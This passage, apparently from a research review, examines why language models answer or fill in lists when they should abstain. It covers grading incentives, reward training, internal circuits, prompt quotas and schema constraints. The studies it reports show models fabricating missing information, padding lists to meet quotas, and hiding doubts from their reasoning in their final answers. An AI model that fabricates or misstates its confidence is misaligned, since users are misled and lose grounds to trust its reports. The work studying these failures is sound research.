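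In Tülu 3, instruction tuning and then preference training mostly raised abstention recall, the share of questions a model should decline that it does decline. This is some evidence that the two stages don't generally make a model less likely to decline, so a preference for length is at most part of the explanation for over-identification.

### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Abstention fell in the last stage of Tülu 3's training, which rewarded the model for solving maths problems correctly and for following instructions that a program could verify. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, with the ordinary models they came from. The reasoning models' abstention recall was 24% lower on average.

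Reasoning models were worse at abstaining even in maths and science, the subjects they had trained for. Kirichenko and colleagues made maths and science questions unanswerable by deleting the background information before the final question. The models often made up the missing information and used it to solve the problem. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention recall (the share of unanswerable problems it declined to answer) stayed the same or fell.

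Size hardly helped either. Among Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the 405-billion-parameter version abstained about as well as the 8-billion-parameter one. The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models could internally recognise unsolvable problems without indicating this.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently. Another language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed when Kirichenko and colleagues varied its reasoning effort. But the declines in two model families and in Tülu 3 make it likely that rewarding only correct answers discourages abstention.

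### When guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain this by the way tests are graded. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so declining never scores higher on average than guessing. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

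They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake). A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 70% it should decline, because answering would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

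OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The table adds what each model would have scored per 100 questions under two penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

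o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. With either penalty, it scores far lower, and both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, prompts that stated the scoring rule, including the penalty for wrong answers. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they were still overconfident.

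The same study tested a method that generates two answers to each question and declines if they disagree. Without a stated scoring rule, this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1. Accuracy leaderboards can therefore discourage developers from using a method that helps when wrong answers are penalized.

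That is still indirect evidence about training. Kalai and colleagues argue plausibly that developers choose data and methods partly by looking at test scores, but they didn't train models under different grading rules and compare the results.

### From questions to lists

The grading argument rests on the assumption that declining is never the right answer. An empty list is sometimes correct, so for lists the argument depends on how the test scores empty ones. If the test leaves out cases where the correct list is empty, or gives a correct empty list zero, returning something never scores lower than returning nothing, as with questions.

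The contest that Khalil and Mourad entered gives 1 for a correct empty list. It gives 0 for listing anything when the right list is empty, and 0 for returning nothing when it isn't. The organisers' own baseline system never returned an empty list, so it scored zero on every item that called for one. Let q be the probability that nothing qualifies, and let f be the F1 that a model's list would get on average if something did. An empty list then scores q on average and the model's list scores (1 − q)f, so the empty list is better when

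q > f/(1 + f)

For f = 0.67, the F1 of the student's list in the earlier worked example, the empty list has the higher expected score once q is above 0.40. For a weak list with f = 0.3, the threshold is 0.23. Under this rule, a model can raise its expected score by returning nothing even when something probably qualifies, because a poor list would score little.

Tests that pool all their items into one F-score push the other way. If N items qualify and the model marks M items, of which TP are correct, the formula from the first section becomes

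F_b = (1 + b²)TP / (b²N + M)

Marking one more item that has a probability p of qualifying adds (1 + b²)p to the numerator of the F-score, on average, and 1 to the denominator. In a large pool, this raises the score whenever p is greater than F_b/(1 + b²). A system with an F1 of 0.67 therefore raises its score by marking any item with more than a 33% chance of qualifying. With an F2 of 0.83, the cut-off is about 17%.

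In the grading argument, these cut-offs correspond to penalties of only 0.5 and 0.2 points for a wrong item. A jargon finder tuned for the best pooled F1 or F2 could therefore mark terms the reader probably knows, even if its probabilities were accurate. There is no public evidence that OpenAI tuned GPT-4 Turbo this way, so this doesn't explain that model's long jargon lists, but marking somewhat too many terms can be a sensible response to the score.

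Kalai and colleagues make a separate argument about pretraining that applies more directly to personalised lists. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors and include many examples of "I don't know". Whether a particular undergraduate has come across a particular term is partly this kind of fact. The reader's field gives some clues, but more examples of empty lists wouldn't give the model the missing information about the reader.

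### Rewards for declining and for finding faults

If rewarding only right answers discourages models from declining, one remedy is to reward declining too. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives the model an extra action that ends its output and earns a fixed reward. The size of that reward controls how often the model declines. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *TIAR* (2026) reports strong gains on unanswerable questions for two models of about 8 billion parameters.

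*Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards the model for identifying what information is missing, so a blanket "I don't know" receives less reward. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way became much better at handling unanswerable questions and still did well on answerable ones.

On factual questions, however, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gains from training Qwen3-14B with a score that penalised mistakes and permitted abstention. A separate component that learned which of the model's answers to keep did better. On TriviaQA, it kept answers to 30.9% of questions, with an error rate of 14.5% among those answers, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a filter based on the model's own confidence.

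The difference may arise because *Abstain-R1* uses questions whose missing information a model can notice by reading them, while trivia questions require it to judge its own memory. Finding the companies in a news story is more like the first task, while picking out jargon a particular reader won't know is more like the second, since the abstract doesn't show what that reader knows.

How often a model answers also depends heavily on the reward for saying "I don't know". Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on school maths problems. When it answered, it was right 70.1% of the time. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one 0, answering gives a higher average score as long as "I don't know" scores less than about 0.70. In every run with a reward below that threshold, the model still answered more than 20% of the problems at the end of training. When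 the reward for declining was high enough, every run ended with the model answering 20% or fewer, even though it could have solved most of them.

They ran a similar experiment on finding bugs, where a verdict of "correct" is the empty answer. They trained two small code models to judge Python programs, half of which had a bug. A model earned a fixed reward for calling any program correct, and a different reward for calling it buggy and supplying an input that made it fail. When the reward for a failing input was about four times the reward for "correct", one model ended up calling only 45% of the correct programs correct, and the other 52%. When the ratio was a little under three, both judged correct programs about as well as they had before this training.

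The model got no reward for its false alarms, because no input can make a correct program fail, and it would have been rewarded every time for calling those programs correct. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the false alarms to spillover between examples, where each update that made "buggy" more likely for a buggy program also made it more likely for the correct ones. A model can therefore learn to report faults that aren't there even when its training rewards the right empty answer, if the reward for finding a fault is much larger.

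## How the choice between answering and declining is made inside the model

Training changes how likely a model is to answer, but the model still chooses between answering and declining each time someone asks it something. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) traced this choice to specific parts of ten open models. Like most of the research on training, their study used questions rather than requests for lists.

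### The margin between answering and declining

Before a model writes its first token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Nguyen and colleagues picked out 17 tokens that usually start a phrase such as "I don't know" or "Insufficient information", including "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Unknown". They counted all other tokens as the start of an answer. The margin is then

margin = highest answering score − highest declining score

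Suppose someone asks who will win an election in 2060. The model gives "The" a score of 14.0, the highest of any token that begins an answer, and "I" a score of 12.5, the highest of any token that begins a refusal. The margin between them is +1.5, so a model that always picks the top-scoring token starts to answer. Because scores are logarithmic, "The" is about 4.5 times (e^1.5) as probable as "I". If "I" had scored 15.0, the margin would be −1.0 and the model would decline. In the study, the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or declined in 97.6% of cases.

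The ten models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Each model received 1,000 questions, half of them answerable, from each of three benchmarks: SQuAD 2.0, KUQ and MuSiQue. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension. The unanswerable questions in KUQ, such as open research problems, have no known answer, and those in MuSiQue require several documents, one of which is missing.

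The margin separated the two kinds of question fairly well. Its mean AUROC was 0.811, so a random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time (chance is 50%). But the models still answered an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. They also declined many questions they should have answered. The table averages the published rates over the ten models.

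| Benchmark | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 10% | 42% |
| All three | 27% | 29% |

These models answered too often on SQuAD 2.0, where the right response is closest to an empty answer, but declined too often on MuSiQue, so they have no general bias against declining.

Some of the unwarranted answers also look defensible. One SQuAD 2.0 question asks which party had many key figures return to parliament, but the passage says only that many of Labour's key figures did not. Ministral 3B replied that they did not return. This more or less corrects the false premise, but it counts as an error because it doesn't start by declining.

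### Finding the parts that matter

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the information at each position. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the token scores. The margin can therefore be written as a sum too:

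margin = constant + contribution of part 1 + contribution of part 2 + …

A positive contribution favours answering and a negative one favours declining. (The model rescales the total before computing the scores, but the sum is calculated with that scale fixed.) For example, Llama 3.2 3B answered "yes" to a KUQ question about whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis. The margin was +7.94, and one MLP in layer 19 contributed +8.27. The other contributions added up to −0.33, slightly in favour of declining.

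A large contribution doesn't prove that a part matters for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, since it might be the same for both. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with gates, which are adjustable dials that scale a part's output from 0 (removed) to 1 (unchanged). They put gates on 72 to 87 promising parts in each model, left the model's own weights alone, and proceeded in three steps:

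1. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those settings, they added pressure to open every gate. If a gate stayed closed anyway, they labelled the part abstention-promoting.
3. They went back to the settings from step 1 and added pressure to close every gate. If a gate stayed open anyway, they labelled the part commitment-promoting, meaning that it favours an answer.

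They discarded parts whose gates only followed the pressure. The remaining parts, which they call the commit-abstain circuit, made up a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and MLPs, with a range of 2.0% to 11.8%.

A part labelled commitment-promoting could actually push the model towards declining. A gate stays open if its part helps to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so a part that pushed strongly towards declining on unanswerable questions and did nothing on answerable ones would get this label. This may explain the odd result that when Nguyen and colleagues removed all the commitment-promoting parts, the model switched from declining to answering on 31.7% of questions and switched the other way on only 3.4%.

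### An early push and a late correction

The order of the contributions is easier to interpret. On unanswerable questions, the running total moved towards answering for about the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually declined. The total then dropped sharply below zero when the model declined, but when it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through and fell too late to change the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models contain a signal for declining, but that it often fails to overcome the earlier push towards answering.

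Amplifying the abstention-promoting parts by up to three times reduced the rate of unwarranted answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of needless declining from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the commitment-promoting parts had the opposite effects. When amplified ten times or more, the commitment-promoting parts nearly eliminated needless declining, but the abstention-promoting parts never came close to eliminating unwarranted answers.

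Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the declining signal is inherently weaker, but the moderate amplification is better evidence. Amplifying one part a thousandfold drowns out most of what the model has computed, and a garbled first token would almost always count as an answer because only 17 tokens count as declining.

The circuit also leaves out some of the push towards answering. In the Labour example, the circuit's parts contributed −5.22, but the full margin was +1.37, so the rest of the model must have contributed about +6.6. The circuit alone gave the same sign as the full margin for 88.4% of questions.

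### A better decision from the same signals

If summing the circuit's contributions into a margin loses useful information, a program that reads them separately should do better. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from these contributions whether a question was answerable. Their policy was to decline when the predicted probability was too low, which raised accuracy to 81.4%, from 69.2% using the sign of the margin. A similar network that read the same number of parts from outside the circuit reached about 69%.

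Most of the gain came from a drop in needless declining, from 32.0% to 12.7%. Since half of the questions were answerable, the accuracy figures imply that unwarranted answers fell only from about 30% to 25%. The gain was much larger on KUQ (22 points) than on SQuAD 2.0 (8 points) or MuSiQue (7 points).

The policy improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 points on two benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. The average includes two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, for which Nguyen and colleagues located the circuit and trained the policy again. Information outside the circuit is also useful. HaMI, an existing detector that reads a model's internal state more broadly, averaged about 79% on the original three benchmarks.

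### When a familiar name suppresses declining

Work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, seems to give the opposite account. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of the model from features, which are internal signals that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seems to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for familiar people and topics suppress this group.

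When the model was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppressed its "can't answer" features, and it replied that it had no record of him. When it was asked about Michael Jordan, the recognition features were active and it answered "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues activated the recognition features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

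Recognition features can be active for a name even when the model can't answer the question correctly. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the recognition features were weakly active, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Some were active almost only for films, songs, cities and basketball players that the model knew facts about, and others almost only for unknown ones. The features were found in base models but also affected the chat versions. Strengthening an "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The feature also reduced attention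 to the entity's name in later heads, some of which normally retrieve facts about the entity. These results suggest that fine-tuning taught the chat model to decline using a signal that pretraining had already produced.

The evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from a few selected prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their account is also incomplete, because activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt did not make the model decline.

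### Detecting a problem without acting on it

All three studies suggest that a model can answer even when it contains information that should lead it to decline. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, measured this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked it about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A simple classifier reading the model's internal state distinguished the two perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

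A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers can "steer" the model by adding a chosen pattern, or direction, to it. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that detected invented names was almost perpendicular to the one that made the model decline (a cosine of 0.12, where 1 means identical). Steering with another direction, which perfectly separated invented names from real ones, made the model decline less often. A direction rotated slightly towards declining raised the rate of declining from 13% to 60% on plausible-sounding inventions, while the model wrongly declined one of 55 real questions.

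The angle between the two directions doesn't explain the behaviour on its own, because Llama 3.2 1B had a similar angle but declined every question about an invented name. These tests used small models and at most a few dozen questions per group.

Models also give some wrong answers without any underlying uncertainty that a developer could bring out. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, sampled several answers to each factual question and sorted the errors by how consistently the model repeated them. Steering the model towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors it seldom repeated, but by only 2 to 5 points on those it repeated almost every time.

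### Whether the accounts conflict

Declining is the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, while in the ten open models the push towards answering comes first. But the studies measured different things. Lindsey and colleagues traced how features activate and suppress one another, while Nguyen and colleagues added up each part's direct effect on the first token. If a familiar name suppressed a "can't answer" feature halfway through the model, the second method would show only a weaker push towards declining in the later layers. Both accounts could therefore be true of the same model. Llama 3.1 8B offers some support for this, since it has both the recognition features and a commit-abstain circuit, although the two teams used different questions.

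The Karpathy error may help explain the unwarranted answers. A question about monitoring multiple sclerosis contains only familiar terms, and a SQuAD 2.0 paragraph is full of names that fit the question. If familiarity makes a model less likely to decline, it will tend to answer such questions even when it has no answer. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this. Gemma and Llama also differed from each other when Galeone and colleagues asked them about invented names, so the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku may not hold in other models.

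### From "I don't know" to an empty list

None of these studies tested empty lists. Under Nguyen and colleagues' definition, an opening bracket, "None" and "No" all count as the start of an answer, so a model that correctly returned an empty list would be scored as answering. The choice between an empty list and a filled one also comes later, after the opening bracket.

Different kinds of declining seem to share some mechanisms. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) found separate directions in Qwen3-4B for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. Steering with one also affected the others, which suggests that they overlap.

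*Dr. No* (2026) steered models that handle both images and text, with less encouraging results. Steering worked unevenly, and the features it used mainly captured mismatches between the image, the question and the answer options. Cases where only the correct option was missing were different, because the image and question could still imply a valid answer. The right response in those cases is "none of the above", which is closer to an empty answer than "I don't know" is.

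Researchers could test empty lists directly by measuring the score margin between the closing bracket and the highest-scoring start of an item, just after the opening bracket. They could then remove the parts of the model that affect "I don't know" and see whether it closes the list more or less often. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) already does something similar for a single word. It prompts the model to reply "unanswerable" when the text lacks the answer, and selects the direction that most strongly promotes that word.

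For jargon, such a test would also have to vary the reader while keeping the abstract the same. The recognition features track what the model has learned, which can include terms an undergraduate has never seen.

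## How the request and the output format exclude an empty answer

A model may also list something because the prompt doesn't allow for an empty answer. "List the jargon terms" implies that the abstract contains some, and "the top ten" asks for a fixed number. The examples in a prompt may all have non-empty answers, and the output format may require a value. Researchers have tested quotas and required values on documents where nothing qualifies. There is less evidence on wording and examples, and most of it comes from other kinds of task.

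### Requests that assume there is something to find

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "List the jargon terms in this abstract" presupposes that there are some, while "Does this abstract contain any jargon?" does not. Linguists say listeners accommodate a false presupposition when they go along with it and reject it when they object. To return an empty list, a model has to reject the presupposition in the request.

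Models vary a lot in how often they reject a question's false presupposition. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) used 1,104 German questions about things politicians had supposedly done at a rival party's conference, such as giving a speech. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 84% of its replies, and Mistral 7B in 2%.

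*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) compared questions that presuppose a thing exists with questions that don't. It asked six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters about more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". The models treated an invented thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant.

The closest test on a list task found a smaller effect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Dekun Yang (2026) had six models find errors in passages by English learners. Changing the prompt from "Does this text have errors?" to "This text has errors—find them" made a statistically significant difference for only two models, which reported about 0.6 more errors per passage. But every passage had at least three errors, so the test can't show whether the second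 wording makes a model invent errors in a clean text.

Some prompts discourage an empty answer much more strongly. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of code-review software, includes a prompt for a second review with the warning that the first one "likely MISSED important bugs". It allows an empty list only if the model is "absolutely certain" that there are none, and a reviewer can seldom be that sure. Asking for a correction also implies that there is a fault, which may partly explain why Jin and Chen's models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and fix them. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports the same pattern.

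Having a model check each presupposition first can produce more errors than accepting them all. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found false presuppositions in about 13% of 100 real chatbot questions. When Gemini 3 Flash checked presuppositions about cancer without sources, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. If 13% of presuppositions were false, that checker would be right about 41% of the time, compared with 87% for accepting every presupposition.

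### Quotas

*Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested quotas on 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports. Each document contained zero to six items of the kind requested. Eight open models, with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters, returned their lists as JSON, a text format that programs can read. Every prompt included a JSON schema, which describes the fields the output should have and can set a minimum length for a list.

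The main results come from documents with fewer items than the number in the prompt, which was three or five. A list counted as padded if it had more entries than the document had true items.

| Number in the prompt | Padded lists |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| "Up to k" (average of five wordings) | 42.7% |
| "Return the top k" | 44.2% |
| "Extract exactly k" | 59.7% |
| Minimum of k in the schema, not enforced | 55.4% |

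In one case, an email contained one request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence saying that the accounting group knew the answer would be a guess, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

Most of the extra entries were real text of the wrong kind, like the wrong vulnerabilities in Qian's threat reports, so a program that checks whether each entry appears in the document would miss about half of them. Qwen3.5-9B padded its lists more often when it reasoned first (81% to 83% of lists) than when it didn't (43% to 47%), although its reasoning usually mentioned that the document had too few items.

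A quota can also shorten a list. Every instruction wording that included a number made lists shorter on average, mainly by shortening the longest ones, even though more lists were padded. Yang similarly found that stated numbers could raise or lower the number of errors models reported. When the prompt gave a number of errors that was two too high instead of two too low, a difference of four, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors. The two Gemini models barely changed.

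A model can report the right number of errors without finding the right ones. When the prompt didn't give the number of errors, GPT-5.4 reported about seven too many per passage. When the prompt gave the true number, the model's count was almost perfect, but its score for locating the errors stayed at about 0.20 out of 1. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one of them. When the prompt stated that there were six, it kept that one and added five false ones, including four spaces that weren't in the text.

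### Examples that all contain items

The worked examples often included in prompts can affect how readily a model answers yes. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B judge whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. Each prompt had four examples. When two or three of the examples were rejections, the model accepted about as many answers as human judges did. When three were acceptances, it accepted 86.0% of answers on one dataset, where the humans accepted 56.5%, and 83.0% on another, where the humans accepted 63.5%.

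If accepting an answer is like marking a term, mostly positive examples would make models mark too many terms, and mostly negative ones might do little harm. But only one set of four examples had three acceptances, and its mix of question types was also different. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models on medical images and found a more even effect, with positive predictions rising roughly in line with the share of positive examples. The exceptions were two chest X-ray prompts with only positive examples, the case most like a jargon prompt whose examples include no empty list.

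Neither study asked for a list. Khalil and Mourad's prompts included examples that ended in "none", and their system returned most of the empty lists it should have, but they didn't report results without those examples. Empty lists are probably less likely when every example has a non-empty answer, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

### What a required field rules out

A schema can require a field and still allow an empty answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* requires every field to be present, but a list can still be an empty pair of brackets unless the developer also sets a minimum length.

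A field that requires a single value can exclude an empty answer. If a "sentiment" field accepts only "positive", "negative" or "mixed", the model has no valid way to indicate that there is no evidence. Developers can add a no-answer option, such as null. OpenAI warns that a model will try to follow the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and can make up values as a result.

Sometimes the prompt requires a made-up value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, requires the model to fill in certain fields even when their values are missing. Unless the schema supplies a default, the model should put "#" in a text field and the first permitted option in a fixed-choice field. A reader can recognise "#" as a gap, but the first option looks like a real finding.

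### The same missing evidence in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how much the format alone matters. The inputs were 40 social media posts with their engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting, which the posts gave them no way of knowing. They answered in one of three formats:

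- two to four sentences of prose
- a JSON schema with a no-answer option in every field, either "insufficient evidence" or null
- a JSON schema with required fields for the overall sentiment, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction, and no such option.

Any definite claim about the replies counted as fabrication. A program scored the JSON and another language model judged the prose. The table shows how often each model fabricated, usually across 40 trials per format.

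| Model | Prose | No-answer option | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence that a format can cause fabrication. It recognised that the evidence was missing almost every time it answered in prose and every time it had a no-answer option, but it made up an answer in all 40 trials with required fields. The format can't be the main cause for most of the other models, because the nine open models fabricated in at least 65% of trials even in prose. One possible reason is that a question about how people are reacting presupposes that the post shows their reactions.

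Adding a no-answer option didn't help most of the open models. Eight of the nine used it in at most 8% of trials, while Gemma 4 26B used it in 40%. Usman's claim that all nine ignored it is therefore slightly too strong.

When the fields were required, Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, wrote an explanation in prose instead of JSON in all 40 trials, and Opus, the largest, did so in 39 of 53. Sonnet usually filled in the form, even when it had a no-answer option. Usman concludes that this resistance comes from training rather than size. The results show that it doesn't simply increase with size, but Usman didn't examine how Anthropic trained the models.

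A second test used 20 customer support tickets that recorded details such as priority and previous contacts, but had no transcript of the call. GPT-5.5 fabricated in 0% of trials in prose or with a no-answer option and in 100% with required fields, almost the same as in the first test. None of the Claude models fabricated in any format. Sonnet had readily described the mood of a crowd it couldn't see in the first test, but here it declined all 20 times to fill in the required fields about the customer. When the tickets included the transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't just declining everything.

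### Constrained decoding

With an ordinary prompt, a model can ignore the schema, as Haiku did. Constrained decoding prevents this by limiting which tokens the model can write:

1. The model gives every possible next token a probability.
2. A separate program compares the text so far with the schema and works out which tokens could come next in a valid output.
3. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
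4. The system picks one of the remaining tokens and repeats the process until the output is complete.

Suppose a model has just opened a list of jargon terms. It gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.9 and the quotation mark that would start a term a probability of 0.1. If the schema allows an empty list, the model will probably close it. If the schema requires at least one term, the program enforcing the schema rules out the closing bracket, and the quotation mark's probability rises to 1. The model then has to write a term, even though an empty list was much more likely without the requirement.

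Usman used constrained decoding with five of the open models. When the fields were required and there was no no-answer option, the models fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials. This adds little, because all five had already fabricated in 100% of trials without the constraint. A more informative test allowed "insufficient evidence" or null, so the constraint never blocked an honest answer. The models still fabricated every time, and none used a no-answer option for the sentiment, themes or representative reaction in any of their 40 trials. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were able to produce such an answer, since they did so 12 times in total for a less important field about how controversial the post was.

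Usman interprets this as the models avoiding the option when choosing it would mean giving up an answer. A simpler explanation is that the models gave "positive" a higher probability than "insufficient evidence". The test left out GPT-5.5 and the Claude models, so it doesn't show how those models would behave if they couldn't break the format.

Barali and Paudel measured the effect of the constraint by changing the decoding but not the prompt. On 105 documents with nothing to list, the model returned a non-empty list 42.3% of the time when the one-item minimum was not enforced and 82.4% of the time when it was. In most of the remaining cases, the model presumably filled the required slot with a placeholder such as "none found".

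Barali and Paudel's models also made better use of a no-answer option than Usman's did. When the prompt and the enforced schema allowed "N/A", the rate of non-empty lists fell to 30.0%. These models were mostly newer and larger than Usman's, and the prompt explained when to use "N/A". In tests with larger minimums, the two smallest models hardly used the option, which fits Usman's results.

Researchers disagree about how much constrained decoding affects accuracy on reasoning problems. *The Format Tax* (2026) attributes most of the loss to asking for a format. Accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking for JSON barely reduced accuracy, while enforcing it reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 25.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The constraint clearly matters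 when the right answer is an empty list, because it can prevent the model from returning one.

### Fixed choices, free text and instructions not to infer

In the support-ticket test, GPT-5.5 made up a sentiment in all 20 trials with required fields, but it never made up a quotation, instead writing "no quote available" or something similar in that field. However, the abstract of *PhantomFill* states that the model quotes customers it never heard.

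Usman attributes the difference to what each field can hold. A text field has room for a disclaimer, but a fixed-choice field accepts only the listed values. If none of them means "unknown", every valid choice is a claim. GPT-5.5 chose "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three previous contacts. A human agent might well make the same guess, but someone reading the field couldn't tell that it was a guess.

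Lists with a minimum length fall in between. Usman groups them with fixed-choice fields, but GPT-5.5 made up complaints in only 3 of 20 trials. A free-text list can include a disclaimer as an entry. For the same reason, a jargon list that accepts any text is less restrictive than one whose entries must come from a fixed glossary.

Telling a model not to guess may not stop it from fabricating an answer. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer sentiment reduced fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. When the output had required fields, the instruction made no difference for GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, went from fabricating every time to filling every field with null. Opus mostly avoided fabricating with or without the instruction.

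The likely reason is that the model can't obey the instruction and also choose one of the permitted values. Usman suggests that models learn in training to treat the format as a firm rule and abstention as a softer preference. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The study also ran only ten trials per model with this instruction. Even ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true fabrication rate as low as about 72%, so the instruction may have had an effect that the test missed.

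### The cost of breaking the format

Haiku's explanations were honest, but a program that expects JSON can't use them and would treat them as a technical failure. Usman calls these replies refusals, but they are abstentions, because the model declined for lack of evidence. OpenAI's separate refusal value might not help, because OpenAI describes it as a signal for safety refusals.

On the support tickets, Opus returned valid JSON in its own layout, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This still broke the required schema, but a developer could write a program to recognise it. Across all the models and formats Usman tested, only one combination, a leading commercial model with a no-answer option, avoided both fabrication and broken formats.

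An automatic retry can also undo an honest answer. Some software libraries check each reply against the schema and send it back with an error message if it doesn't fit. Barali and Paudel sent back each list that was shorter than the minimum once. For Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the share of these lists with too many entries from 10.0% to 69.0%. Kimi K3, a large model from Moonshot AI, started at 14.0% and reached 78.3%. They didn't test retries on prose explanations like Haiku's, but a model that declined at first might comply when it received the same demand again.

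### Two schemas for a jargon list

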